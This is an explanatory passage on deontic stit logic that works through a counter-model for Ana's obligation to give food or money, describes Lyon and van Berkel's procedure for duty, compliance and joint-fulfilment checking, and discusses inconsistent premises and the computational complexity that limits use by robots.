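⊙[Ana cstit: F ∨ M] → ⊙[Ana cstit: F]

If the implication is false somewhere, then F ∨ M is true in every world that is ideal for Ana, and F is false in at least one of them. M must be true in that world. This involves no contradiction, so the implication isn't valid. A single world in which Ana gives money and F is false is enough for a counter-model.

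Ana has only one choice in that counter-model, and she ought to give money, so the model doesn't show that she is free to choose. A robot therefore shouldn't conclude that it may choose between two ways of helping merely because it can't prove a duty to use either one. It must prove the latitude formula, including both permissions. The language of Lyon and van Berkel's logic can express this formula, and their procedure can determine whether it follows from the robot's premises.

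They describe three uses for the procedure:

- **Duty checking:** Does the agent have a certain obligation, given its other obligations and the facts?
- **Compliance checking:** Does a choice that the agent is considering comply with its obligations?
- **Joint fulfilment checking:** Can the agent still fulfil all its obligations together?

If Ana ought to give food or money and can't bring food, duty checking confirms that she ought to give money. Her incompatible promises to Ben and Dora are harder to handle. Horty's logic rules out conflicts of duty, so if we enter both promises as duties and add that she can keep only one, the premises are inconsistent. Any conclusion follows from inconsistent premises, including that Ana ought to rob Ben. Anyone using the procedure should check that the premises are consistent before relying on its answers.

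Lyon and van Berkel's models mark worlds as ideal instead of giving them values. Their procedure can therefore derive the consequences of Ana's duty to help, but it can't compare food with money to determine whether she has that duty.

Lyon and van Berkel cite complexity results for stit logic without obligations. With one agent, the decision problem is NP-complete, like the problem of whether a formula of ordinary propositional logic can be true. All known algorithms for NP-complete problems may take exponential time in the worst case, though many practical cases are manageable. With several agents, the decision problem is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. The logic with obligations contains the one without, so it is at least as hard. Lyon and van Berkel accept that logical methods may be too slow for decisions that an agent has to make quickly.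 A hospital could use the procedure to examine a robot's code before the night shift, but a robot at the bedside may not have time to run it.
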